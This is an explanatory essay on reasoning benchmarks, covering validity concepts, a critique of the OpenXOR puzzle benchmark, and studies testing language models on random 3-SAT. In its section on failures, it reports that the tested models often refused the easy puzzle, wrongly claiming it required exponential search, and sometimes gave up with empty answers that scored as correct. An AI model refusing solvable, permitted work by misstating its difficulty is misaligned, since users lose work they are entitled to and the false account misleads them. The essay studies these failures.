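# Reasoning benchmarks that isolate one capability, and what they lose in realism

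## What it means to test one capability

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Reasoning benchmarks contain problems that take several steps to solve, such as puzzles, proofs, planning tasks and math word problems. Researchers now use them mostly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. These models produce text in small pieces called tokens.

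Most reasoning benchmarks draw on many abilities at once. Some designers instead build isolated tests, where only one ability affects the score, as far as possible. Others build realistic tests, whose tasks come from people's work or closely copy it. An isolated test makes it clearer why a model failed, but its tasks may not resemble anything people would ask a model to do. Designers often try to isolate systematic search, which means exploring possible solutions in an organised way, backtracking from dead ends, until one fits or none is left.

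### One puzzle, several abilities

One example is a small scheduling puzzle told as a story. Four school tutors, Ana, Ben, Caro and Dev, must each teach one class between Monday and Thursday, one tutor a day. Ana is never free on the first day. Ben has to teach on the day right after Caro. Ana and Dev must not have neighbouring days. The answer should contain only the tutors in alphabetical order, each with a day.

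The search is short because Caro and Ben form a pair that fits in only three places. Putting them on Monday and Tuesday leaves Ana and Dev side by side on Wednesday and Thursday, and putting them on Wednesday and Thursday leaves Ana and Dev side by side on Monday and Tuesday, so neither works. Putting them on Tuesday and Wednesday does work, with Dev on Monday and Ana on Thursday.

A model that gets this puzzle wrong may have failed at search, or it may have misread "right after", lost track of which placements it had ruled out, or listed the right timetable by day instead of by name. It also needs a little world knowledge, since the puzzle doesn't include the order of the days. With forty tutors the written working gets much longer, and testers usually set an output budget, the maximum number of tokens that a model may produce for one question. A model could then search correctly but reach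 the limit before it answers. It could also get the puzzle right without searching if the puzzle or a near copy was in its training data, which researchers call contamination.

Ordinary benchmark questions also mix skills. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng et al., 2026) used a language model to list the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five well-known benchmarks, and found an average of 2.9 skills per question. After the researchers merged similar skills, three human annotators checked 780 pairings of a skill with a question and accepted 83.6% of them by majority vote.

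### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For the tutor puzzle, the intended construct is a model's ability to search systematically. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that ability and not about something else.

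No single check establishes that a test measures one capability. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. To support the anxiety reading, the investigator looks for a correlation between scores and other people's ratings of how tense the person is. The investigator also looks for the absence of a correlation with vocational aims, which would count against the ambition reading. By the same logic, scores on a search test should correlate with scores on other search tests and have little to do with how well a model follows formatting instructions.

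A confound is anything other than the target ability that changes the score. Confounds are the main threat to what Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, called internal validity, which is whether the experimenter's change caused the difference seen in that experiment. Suppose a designer goes from four tutors to forty and scores collapse. Internal validity then depends on whether the harder search or the longer answer caused the collapse. External validity is how far the result generalises to other models, puzzles and conditions. Campbell and Stanley, who were writing about research on teaching, wanted designs strong in both but warned that the two are "frequently at odds", because a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other.

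Ecological validity now usually means how well a test's tasks and conditions match those in which people use the ability. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term, used it more narrowly for the correlation between a sensory cue and what it indicates in the world, such as a banana's colour and its ripeness. Kihlstrom (2021) writes in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* that Martin Orne later adapted the term to the question of whether experimental findings carry over to life outside the laboratory, and that both uses are legitimate.

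Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, are more critical of the modern sense. They complain that researchers use it to dismiss experiments but seldom explain what they mean by it, and they want researchers to name the specific context that interests them instead. That seems right for benchmarks too. The tutor puzzle matches the work of a school office fairly well but that of a hospital ward poorly, and calling it "unrealistic" hides the difference.

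Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance on another task that matters. It can be high even when ecological validity is low. In Cronbach and Meehl's illustration, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

### A score as a product

A simple model shows how much damage confounds can do. Suppose that a model solves a question only if every skill the question needs succeeds, and that the skills succeed or fail independently of one another. Then, for a puzzle that needs search, a strict format and a long answer,

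P(success) ≈ P(search) × P(format) × P(length).

If a model searches correctly 90% of the time, gets the format right 80% of the time and copes with the length 70% of the time, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Someone who reads that score as a measure of search will conclude that the model fails at search half the time, when it fails only 10% of the time. A second model with rates of 60% for search, 95% for format and 90% for length scores about 0.51, so it ranks slightly above the first despite being much worse at search.

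The product is only approximate because the skills may not be independent. The first model would score 0.70, the level of its weakest skill, if its failures overlapped as much as possible, and 0.40 if no two fell on the same question. The formula also leaves out lucky guesses. With four answer options, a model that guesses whenever it fails would raise a score of 0.50 to about 0.63. It also omits other ways to reach the answer, such as a remembered solution or a shortcut that makes the search unnecessary.

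There is some evidence that scores behave more like products than like sums. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave eleven language models 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds, under as many as three conditions each, and compared statistical models of the results. In the product version, which specialists call noncompensatory, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

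p = ∏ₖ σ(θᵢₖ − bⱼₖ),

where θᵢₖ is the model's ability on skill *k*, bⱼₖ is the question's difficulty on that skill, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The rival version adds the abilities together before applying σ, so that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

With two skills, the product version predicted held-out answers best, with a prediction error of 0.325, compared with 0.353 for the additive version and 0.357 for a version with a single planning ability. Accuracy improved only modestly, from 84.7% of answers predicted correctly to 86.1%. None of the language models had more than 27 billion parameters, so results may differ for the strongest current systems.

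Huang and colleagues distinguish two skills in planning, which they interpret as judging single moves and their immediate effects, and working out which states a plan can reach at all. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved the first skill but did little for the second. A benchmark designed to isolate "planning" may therefore test a mixture of the two.

### Removing the other factors, or measuring them

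One remedy is to push the other factors in the formula towards 1 by accepting any readable format, allowing plenty of tokens and stating the rules in a few plain lines. With format and length at 1, the first model's score becomes 0.9, which now measures its search ability.

Alternatively, the designer can leave the other factors in place, measure them separately and divide them out. Puzzles too easy to get wrong would show how often the format alone causes a failure, and asking the model to copy out a long solution would do the same for length. Dividing 0.504 by 0.8 × 0.7 recovers 0.9 for search. But small errors in the side tests can distort this estimate. If they overstate the success rates for format and length by 0.05 each, it falls to 0.79.

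Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question separately for each ability it requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates how much a question demands of one ability, one kind of knowledge or some extraneous factor, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. Many benchmarks required abilities that their designers did not claim to measure, or had too few questions at some levels of the ability they did claim to measure.

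One extraneous factor is volume. An exercise that requires ten correct simple additions is much harder than one that requires a single addition, though the arithmetic is the same. If errors are independent, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

### What 445 benchmarks do

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers design benchmarks in practice. They started with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445. The reviewers coded how each paper defined what it measured, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what it claimed.

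One of the eight recommendations in the review by Bean and colleagues is to measure the target phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". The review advises designers to test side skills such as world knowledge separately and adjust the scores, and to allow retries so that a formatting slip does not count as a reasoning failure. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it suggests letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, so the score does not depend on the model's arithmetic.

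In practice, benchmarks often fall short of this. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 21.1% require specific output formats, which can be difficult for models in their own right. Constructed tasks, which designers invent for the test, appear in 40.7%, and 28.5% use only these. Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks. The figures on realism are uncertain because when two reviewers coded the same paper, their answers on how closely the task resembled a real application overlapped by only 32% on average, the lowest agreement on any question.

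The review also reports that 31.2% of the papers compare their results with a more realistic setting. That figure appears to include 119 benchmarks that the reviewers coded as already realistic. Only 23 papers, about 5%, made an actual comparison. The review covers only conference papers, so it may miss benchmarks that companies released elsewhere.

### The designer's usual measures, and their price

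Designers of isolated tests tend to make the same three choices. They keep the task language small, meaning the set of operations and symbols used to state and answer a task. Li (2025), in *Reasoning*, uses a search puzzle with two operations, which is about as small as a task language can be, and *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) contains visual puzzles with almost no words. Designers also use a generator, a program that makes new instances with checkable answers, so that a model is less likely to have seen them before. Finally, they include a hardness parameter, a number that makes instances harder without changing the rules, such as the number of tutors.

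In the product, a small task language pushes the reading and world-knowledge factors towards 1, fresh instances prevent the model from answering from memory, and the hardness parameter should change the search factor while leaving the others alone. But raising the hardness parameter often makes instances longer as well as harder, and a stripped-down notation may be unfamiliar enough to become a confound itself. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) acknowledges that formal benchmarks, which aim to test deduction in its purest form, "introduce their own complications", and addresses this with a minimal proof language that fits in one short prompt.

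Critics object more to the loss of realism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many standard benchmarks consist of synthetic or tightly constrained tasks with little resemblance to professional work, which is messy and often ambiguous. Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, quotes Steve Hanks making a similar complaint about experiments in Tileworld, a simple simulated environment where a software agent had at most four possible actions and complete, free information about its world. Hanks thought such results would matter only if researchers could study the simulated features in isolation and the lessons still held once the simplifications were relaxed.

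Cohen replied that controlled experiments can become irrelevant but don't have to, and that the best protection is a real research question behind the experiment. That helps with choosing a test, but it does not meet Hanks's condition. The claim that models which search well among tutors and days will also search well through a real school's timetable is one of predictive validity, and checking it requires testing the same models on both.

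## OpenXOR: a two-operation puzzle meant to test search

Zixi Li's November 2025 paper *Reasoning* presents a puzzle, OpenXOR, as a benchmark that isolates systematic search. Li asks whether language models can reason or only reproduce patterns from reasoning they have read. The paper also includes a theory, in which reasoning means applying an operation to a state repeatedly until the state stops changing, and OpenLM, a small neural network that Li designed to fit the theory.

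### The puzzle and the claim

Each instance consists of a row of bits (0s and 1s), a target and some checkpoints. The solver keeps a running value, which starts at 0, and goes through the row from left to right, choosing one of two operations at each bit. XOR ("exclusive or") flips the running value if the bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. NOP ("no operation") always leaves it alone. A checkpoint is the running value required at a certain position, and the target is the value required at the end. The answer is a list of XORs and NOPs, one for each bit.

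Li's test instances have 2,048 bits and about 20 checkpoints. That allows 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible answers, a number with 617 digits. Li expects solvers to need search because an early choice can make a later checkpoint fail. A solver might choose XOR at position 100, find out at position 200 that it needed NOP, and have to go back.

In a table of well-known benchmarks, Li lists confounds such as language, memorisation and calculation. For OpenXOR the entry is "Minimal (XOR/NOP only)". Li then proposes four criteria for future benchmarks:

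1. Designers should prove that the task is hard, using complexity theory or information theory.
2. They should minimise confounds by using a simple task language and requiring no domain knowledge.
3. They should generate instances, to avoid memorisation and contamination.
4. Benchmarks should test different kinds of computation, such as search, planning and verification.

The second and third are common practice among designers of isolated tests. The first is rarer and more demanding, and is the one that causes problems for OpenXOR.

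Li tested two language models on 100 instances: GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The prompt explained the rules, showed three to five short solved examples and asked for the full list of operations. Neither model produced a valid attempt, so both scored 0%. OpenLM, which has about 100,000 parameters, solved 76% after Li trained it on 1,000 shorter instances, with 512 bits and about 5 checkpoints each. An ordinary backtracking program solved all 100.

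Li concludes that language models, which write their output one token after another, are structurally incompatible with backtracking search. No one seems to have published a reply to the paper or a replication of its results. The analysis below is therefore new, but most of it is easy to check with school algebra.

### One pass solves every instance

Number the bits b₁, b₂ and so on, and let xᵢ be 1 if the solver chooses XOR at position *i* and 0 if the solver chooses NOP. An XOR on a 1-bit flips the running value, and nothing else does. The running value is therefore 1 exactly when the number of such flips is odd. A checkpoint that requires the value *v* after position *k* amounts to the equation

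b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ = v (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that only whether the sum is odd or even matters. The target is one more equation of the same kind, for the last position.

These equations overlap, because each one starts again from the first bit. Subtracting each from the next removes the overlap. If the next checkpoint requires the value *w* after position *m*, then

bₖ₊₁xₖ₊₁ + … + bₘxₘ = v + w (mod 2).

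The right-hand side is 0 if the two checkpoints require the same value and 1 otherwise. Each operation now appears in only one equation, so the solver can handle each stretch between checkpoints separately. If the value must flip, it can XOR a single 1-bit in the stretch and choose NOP everywhere else; otherwise it can choose NOP throughout.

This takes one pass over the row, without backtracking. It fails only if the value must flip in a stretch with no 1s, and then the instance has no solution. Li's backtracking program solved every test instance, so this never happens in the test set.

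Li's paper includes a seven-bit example with a target of 1 and one checkpoint, which requires the value 1 at position 3. Li counts positions from 0, so this is the fourth bit. The table compares Li's solution with the one-pass solution.

| Position (counting from 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Li's solution | XOR | XOR | NOP | NOP | XOR | NOP | XOR |
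| Running value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-pass solution | NOP | XOR | NOP | NOP | NOP | NOP | NOP |
| Running value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The running value must go from 0 to 1 before the checkpoint, so the one-pass solver uses XOR on the first 1-bit, at position 2. The target is also 1, so the value doesn't have to change again. Li's pseudocode seems to check the value one step earlier than the worked trace does, but the solution is valid either way.

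Computer scientists have studied much more general puzzles of this kind for decades. *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (Monasson, 2007) describes XORSAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of equations modulo 2 has a solution. The equations can share variables in any pattern, but Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, solves XORSAT in time that grows at most with the cube of the system's size. OpenXOR is easier still, because after the subtraction its equations share no variables.

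Li's backtracking program hardly has to search either. It tries NOP first, so it reaches a checkpoint with the value unchanged. If the value should have flipped, the program goes back to the most recent 1-bit and changes that choice to XOR. With random bits, that 1-bit is right before the checkpoint half the time. If *z* zeros come in between, the program first runs through 2ᶻ dead ends, but only about one checkpoint in a thousand follows ten or more zeros in a row.

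One of Li's baselines is even closer to the solution. Li describes it as a greedy rule that prefers XOR whenever the running value differs from the target. It would solve every instance if it compared the running value with the next checkpoint instead. Even as described, the rule should almost always hit the target, because it would flip the value at the first useful 1-bit and then leave it alone. Li reports that it hit the target only 52.7% of the time, so the code probably doesn't match the description.

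### Why the reduction from 3-SAT fails

Li uses a reduction from 3-SAT to argue that OpenXOR is hard. 3-SAT is a standard hard problem in which every condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. A reduction translates any instance of one problem into an instance of another. If every 3-SAT formula could be translated quickly into an OpenXOR puzzle, a fast method for OpenXOR would also solve 3-SAT quickly, so OpenXOR would be at least as hard as 3-SAT.

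A checkpoint can't express a 3-SAT condition. The condition "at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true" rules out only the case where all three are false, so it allows seven of the eight combinations. A parity condition depends only on whether a count is odd or even, and it allows exactly half. Monasson's first example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 (mod 2), allows four combinations, the three with a single 1 and the one with three 1s.

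Combining several checkpoints does not help. Adding any three solutions of a set of parity equations position by position, modulo 2, always gives another solution, because three copies of each equation's right-hand side add up to that same value. The "at least one" condition lacks this property. (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) all satisfy it, but their sum, (0,0,0), does not. Helper variables make no difference, since the same argument applies to them.

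The one-pass method gives a second reason to reject the reduction. If the translation were correct and quick, anyone could quickly solve any 3-SAT formula by translating it and making one pass over the resulting bits. That would prove P = NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Almost all complexity theorists believe this is false.

### Rare solutions and hard search

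Li's first criterion also allows designers to prove hardness from information theory. For OpenXOR, the natural argument of that kind is that valid answers are extremely rare. Each of the 20 checkpoints and the target rules out half of the remaining answers, so only one answer in 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, is valid. Consistent with this, random answers met 50.2% of the checkpoints and 50.1% of the targets, and none met every condition.

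But rarity only determines how long it takes to find a solution by guessing whole answers. In OpenXOR, a solver can meet the conditions one at a time. Similarly, a combination lock with 21 switches has 2.1 million combinations, but if a light beside each switch shows whether it is set correctly, anyone can open the lock by changing each switch at most once.

Complexity theory has many examples of easy problems with enormous numbers of candidate solutions. *Computational Complexity for Physicists* (Mertens, 2002) describes a company that wants to connect its offices by phone as cheaply as possible, using lines that differ in price. With *n* offices there are nⁿ⁻² possible networks without redundant lines. For 100 offices, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet the company can find the cheapest network by starting from one office and repeatedly adding the cheapest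 line between a connected office and an unconnected one. A personal computer can do this for thousands of offices in seconds.

Mertens also compares two problems that look nearly the same. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through *n* cities, and the assignment problem is to match *n* workers with *n* tasks at the lowest total cost. The assignment problem has *n* times as many candidate solutions, but a known method solves it in about n³ steps, while no one knows a method for the travelling salesman problem that is fast on every instance. If difficulty depended only on the size of the search space and the rarity of the best solution, the assignment problem would be the harder of the two.

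Experiments on search programs also show that the number of solutions does not by itself determine how hard a search is. Mammen and Hogg, in *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty*, generated small random puzzles with 10 variables, three possible values for each and a varying number of forbidden pairs of values. Earlier researchers had explained the difficulty of such puzzles by two opposing effects. More constraints leave fewer solutions, which makes search harder, but they also let the program detect dead ends sooner, which makes it easier. If these were the only effects, adding constraints while holding the number of solutions fixed should only make search easier.

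Mammen and Hogg tested this by keeping only puzzles with a given number of solutions, such as exactly one. For some search methods, the search effort still rose and then fell as they added constraints. In the unsolvable puzzles, effort grew with the size of the smallest part that had no solution on its own. Their puzzles were tiny, but the finding fits OpenXOR well, where the smallest part that can go wrong is a single stretch between checkpoints, and a solver never has to look further back than that.

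OpenXOR could still test search in a model that does not notice the algebra, because a puzzle's hardness depends on the method used to solve it. *Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem* (2024) cites a suggestion by Guidetti and Young that random XORSAT may be the hardest of many kinds of random constraint puzzle for programs that start from a random answer and keep changing it. Algebra solves random XORSAT quickly, so a benchmark of general XORSAT instances might reveal whether a model searches blindly or finds the structure.

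OpenXOR lacks the variables shared between many equations that make those instances hard for such programs. A solver can solve every puzzle without algebra by working from left to right and correcting the value before each checkpoint. A high score would not show that a model can search, since finding this method is enough to get one.

Monasson points out that when a general system of XOR equations has no solution, finding the largest number of equations that can hold together is very hard. A random guess satisfies half of them on average, and unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a better proportion. A designer who followed Li's first criterion could base a hard XOR puzzle on this problem, although the answers would be harder to check because the best possible score is hard to compute.

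### What the zeros can reflect

If OpenXOR needs almost no search, the language models' 0% must come from something else. Li sorted their failures into four types.

| Type of failure | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 37% | 42% |
| Reached the maximum length | 28% | 31% |
| Invented constraints that were not there | 22% | 18% |
| Gave an answer the scoring program could not read | 13% | 9% |
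| Made a valid attempt | 0% | 0% |

Refusals are the most common type. In Li's printed example, GPT-OSS-20B declined, saying the problem required a systematic search of an exponentially large space. Li treats this as an honest and correct account of the model's limits, but the model was wrong. The value has to flip in only about half of the 21 stretches, so a valid answer needs about ten well-placed XORs, with NOPs everywhere else. A refusal like this may show poor judgement about the puzzle, but the model never tried to search.

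The invented constraints look more like a failure of reasoning. In one reply, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a checkpoint requiring 1 at position 200 conflicted with one requiring 0 at position 350. A single XOR on any 1-bit between them satisfies both. This is evidence that the model misunderstood how the running value works, which is again a different weakness from poor search.

Length could account for many of the remaining failures. Li reports that GPT-OSS-20B ran out of room at 8,192 tokens. The answer has 2,048 operations, so the limit leaves four tokens per bit for both the working and the answer. If the limit also covers the prompt, as limits on a model's context usually do, the list of bits could use about half of it. Both models can handle far more than 8,192 tokens, so the limit was probably a setting in the test.

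The example Li prints for this type is hard to reconcile with the reported token limit. The model writes a line for each bit, giving the running value, the bit, the choice and the new value, and the output stops at position 1,848. Each line has at least nine words or numbers, so 1,848 lines would take more than 16,000 tokens. Either the model skipped most of the lines, or the limit was higher than reported.

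Even a model that knew the one-pass method and had plenty of room could fail, because it would have to find positions in a list of 2,048 bits and then write exactly 2,048 operations, with the XORs in the right places. If it lost count by one, an XOR would land on a neighbouring bit, which is 0 about half the time. When that bit is 0, the value would not flip, and it would be wrong at every later checkpoint until another slip corrected it. Errors are also known to build up over long answers in other puzzles, notably Tower of Hanoi.

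*LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of difficulty directly. Its tasks ask models to carry out multi-step algorithms, and changing the input can extend the required reasoning to as much as a million tokens. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Models that retrieve facts well from long inputs still often failed at simple checks within their own long working, such as whether a number had already appeared. LongReasonArena is meant to measure long, accurate execution, but in OpenXOR, which is meant to test search, it is a confound, and probably a large one.

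In the product model of a score, one factor of zero makes the whole score zero. If a model never delivers a readable answer of 2,048 operations, its score therefore contains no information about search. A designer can't correct for this by dividing out the side skills, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. Asking the model to list only the positions where it uses XOR, about ten numbers, would remove most of the length confound, though the puzzle would still not require search.

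Li's paper also contains some evidence against the claim that language models cannot even attempt the puzzle. It describes failed answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model missing from the results table. In one example, GPT-4 met the first twelve checkpoints and missed the thirteenth, at position 803. Random choices would meet twelve in a row about once in 4,096 tries. If the example is genuine, GPT-4 tracked the running value for hundreds of bits.

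### The trained network

OpenLM's 76% is even harder to interpret. At each position, the network receives the running value, the position and the next five bits, and chooses XOR or NOP. If the running value violates a checkpoint, the procedure stops and reports failure instead of backtracking to revise earlier choices.

The network's inputs, as Li describes them, also leave out the checkpoints and the target, without which it should fail almost every time. For a fixed row of bits with 20 checkpoint positions and a 1 in every stretch, the checkpoints and the target can require 2²¹ different combinations of values, and any given list of operations satisfies exactly one of them. If the generator chooses the required values at random, a network that does not receive them has about a one in 2.1 million chance of solving an instance, so no amount of training could get it to 76%.

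Something must therefore be missing from the description. The actual code may give the network the next checkpoint's value. The task would then be easy to learn without search, because the network would only have to compare two values and use XOR on the next 1-bit if they differ. Or the generator may follow some regular pattern that makes the required values predictable from the bits, and the network could learn that pattern instead of searching.

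OpenLM met 84.2% of all checkpoints on average. Since it solved 76% of instances completely, it must have met only about 34% of the checkpoints in the remaining 24%, where coin flips would meet half. Li reports that OpenLM hit the target in 89% of instances, so the low figure can't be explained by the procedure stopping at the first violation and never reaching the later checkpoints. If it did, no failed instance could reach the target.

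The comparison with the language models is also uneven. OpenLM can output only XOR or NOP and always outputs one of them for each bit, so it cannot refuse, hit a length limit or use the wrong format. Li trained it on 1,000 instances, while the language models had only a few short examples in the prompt. Any of these differences could produce a large gap between the scores.

Li attributes the gap to architecture, arguing that writing one token after another is incompatible with the kind of search the puzzle demands. But OpenLM also produces its answer one operation at a time, from left to right, without revising it. If its 76% is real, it is evidence that a system can solve most OpenXOR puzzles that way.

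## Random 3-SAT: a search test with a known hard region

Li tried to show that OpenXOR is hard by linking it to 3-SAT. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 3-SAT itself. 3-SAT is a better search test because computer scientists know that it is hard in general and which randomly generated instances tend to be hard.

### A formula solved by hand

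A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about variables that can each be true or false. Each clause offers three options, and at least one of them must hold. The solver has to find values that satisfy every clause or conclude that there are none. This formula has four variables and six clauses:

1. not A, or B, or C
2. not A, or B, or not C
3. not A, or not B, or D
4. not A, or not B, or not D
5. A, or B, or C
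6. A, or not B, or not D

Suppose a backtracking search starts by making A true, which rules out the first option in each of clauses 1 to 4. If B is also true, clause 3 requires D to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false. If B is false, clause 1 requires C to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false. Both choices for B fail, so A must be false, which satisfies clauses 1 to 4. Making B true then satisfies clause 5, and making D false satisfies clause 6. C can have either value.

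Two dead ends ruled out half of the 16 possible assignments. Programs called SAT solvers add many shortcuts to this method and can handle formulas with thousands of variables, but no known method is fast on every 3-SAT formula.

### Where the hard formulas are

The difficulty of a random formula depends largely on its number of clauses per variable. When this ratio is low, most formulas have many solutions, and almost any series of choices leads to one. When it is high, contradictions turn up after a few choices, so a solver can quickly show that no solution exists. In large formulas, the share with a solution drops from nearly all to nearly none around a ratio of 4.267.

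Solvers take longest near this threshold. Solutions there are rare or absent, but a solver often makes many more choices after a bad one before it reaches a contradiction. In Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, the median number of choices the MiniSat solver made on formulas with 75 variables peaked near the threshold and fell on either side.

A small case shows how scarce solutions become. With 10 variables there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments. A random assignment violates a clause only if all three options fail, which happens one time in eight. With 43 clauses, a ratio of 4.3, the expected number of solutions is therefore

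1,024 × (7/8)⁴³ ≈ 3.3.

This average can mislead because a few formulas have many solutions and others have none. The effect is much stronger in larger formulas. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the same calculation gives an average of about 220,000 solutions, yet roughly half of such formulas have none.

### What Hazra and colleagues found

Hazra and colleagues used about 5,000 random formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. They presented the problem either as a bare formula, written as lists of numbers, or as a story about ordering food for a group, in which each clause became a diner. Clause 1 above would become a diner who dislikes dish A, likes dishes B and C, and is satisfied if the order leaves out A or includes B or C. In the main test, models had to list the dishes to order and those to leave out, or return empty lists if no order would satisfy everyone.

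GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well when the ratio of clauses to variables was low or high, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help there. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was more accurate in the hard region than the others were in the easy regions.

R1 changed the researchers' conclusion. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) had also found about 10% accuracy in the hard region, for GPT-4 Turbo, and concluded that language models were "incapable of performing true reasoning". Their 2025 paper describes R1 as a possible step change.

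A side test helps to show that the older models failed at solving the problems, not at reading them. When GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate the food story into a formula for MiniSat to solve, accuracy was close to 100% at every ratio. In the product model of a score, reading the story was therefore a factor near 1. But the stories followed a fixed template, so a simple program could also have translated them.

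### Searching or guessing

The ratio is an unusually good hardness parameter because, as it increases, difficulty rises and then falls while the formula keeps getting longer. This table compares what to expect at different ratios.

| | Low ratio | Near the threshold | High ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the formula | Short | Medium | Long |
| Work for a solver | Little | Most | Less again |
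| Yes/no accuracy of a complete search | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes/no accuracy of guessing from the ratio | High | About 50% | High |

If length were the only problem, accuracy would fall steadily as clauses were added, so a dip followed by a recovery must have another cause. But a dip alone does not show that a model is searching and running out of room to search, because guessing from the ratio of clauses to variables produces one too. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) notes that far from the threshold, this ratio is enough to decide a random formula with high probability.

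Two easier problems help to tell these explanations apart. In 2-SAT each clause has two options, so if one fails the other is forced, and a program can settle the whole formula by following chains of forced choices. 2-SAT has a threshold at a clause-to-variable ratio of 1, but no region that is hard for a good method. The ordinary models' accuracy still dipped at that threshold. The dip fits guessing from surface features better than a difficult search, though the chains may also be harder to follow near the threshold.

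In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one variable without a "not", so a solver can deduce the answer from single known facts without trying alternatives. The ordinary models showed no clear pattern on it. R1 was almost perfect on both problems, so it could follow long chains of deductions. Its remaining errors on 3-SAT more probably came from the search.

Hazra and colleagues also looked at the share of assignments that satisfy a formula, which is 4 out of 16 in the example above. A random guess succeeds that often. The ordinary models did better on formulas where this share was larger, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on it, as one would expect from a systematic search.

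The recovery at high ratios is less informative than it looks. The correct answer to an unsolvable formula is an empty list, and models sometimes returned an empty list because they gave up. In one printed reply, the model said that solving the formula by hand was infeasible, then gave the empty answer. At high ratios, where almost every formula is unsolvable, the scoring program would usually mark such a reply as correct.

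### Limits of small formulas

The figure of 4.267 describes very large formulas. In small ones the change from solvable to unsolvable is gradual and happens later. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) gives a formula, from experiments by Crawford and Auton, for the number of clauses at which half of all random formulas with *n* variables have a solution:

4.258*n* + 58.26*n*^(−2/3).

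For 10 variables this gives about 55 clauses, well above 43, though the estimate is rough at this size. The shift is larger for the smallest formulas. With 3 variables, only eight different clauses exist, and a formula is unsolvable only if it contains all eight. That takes about 22 random clauses on average, or about 7 per variable. Hazra and colleagues reduced this problem by defining the hard region as the range where some formulas had solutions and others did not, but their plots still combine formulas of different sizes.

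Ten variables are also too few for the theory of hard problems to matter much. A program can try all 1,024 assignments almost instantly, but a model that writes out its working needs many tokens to do the same. A wrong assignment fails after about eight clauses on average, so trying everything takes roughly 8,000 clause checks. At ten tokens per check, that is about 80,000 tokens, more than the 32,000 that R1 could use for its working. R1 would have had to skip many assignments, but a fairly short search would have been enough.

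R1's written reasoning does look like a search. Hazra and colleagues annotated examples and matched the steps to known methods. R1 picked variables that appeared often, worked out which values they forced, and went back to earlier choices after a contradiction. It also made mistakes that a solver would not, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses, or treating a variable as set after undoing that choice. It sometimes stopped before exploring every branch. GPT-4o tended to make one choice after another without going back.

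These readings are interpretations of selected examples, and text that resembles a search may not be what produced the answer. One reason for doubt is that R1's working grew longer as the ratio increased and stayed long well above the threshold, where a solver's work falls. Hazra and colleagues attribute this to R1 trying several strategies before concluding that no solution exists.

When Zhang and colleagues asked models to report how many choices they had made, the counts also lacked the solver's peak. Models may invent these counts, so they are weaker evidence about R1 than its written steps, which anyone can check.

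### Are the same formulas hard for models and solvers?

The design assumes that formulas hard for a solver are also hard for a model. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested this with unsolvable formulas built from parity conditions, like those in OpenXOR but with shared variables. The two kinds of formula had almost the same ratio, about 2.7, but a solver hit up to 51 times as many contradictions on one kind as on the other.

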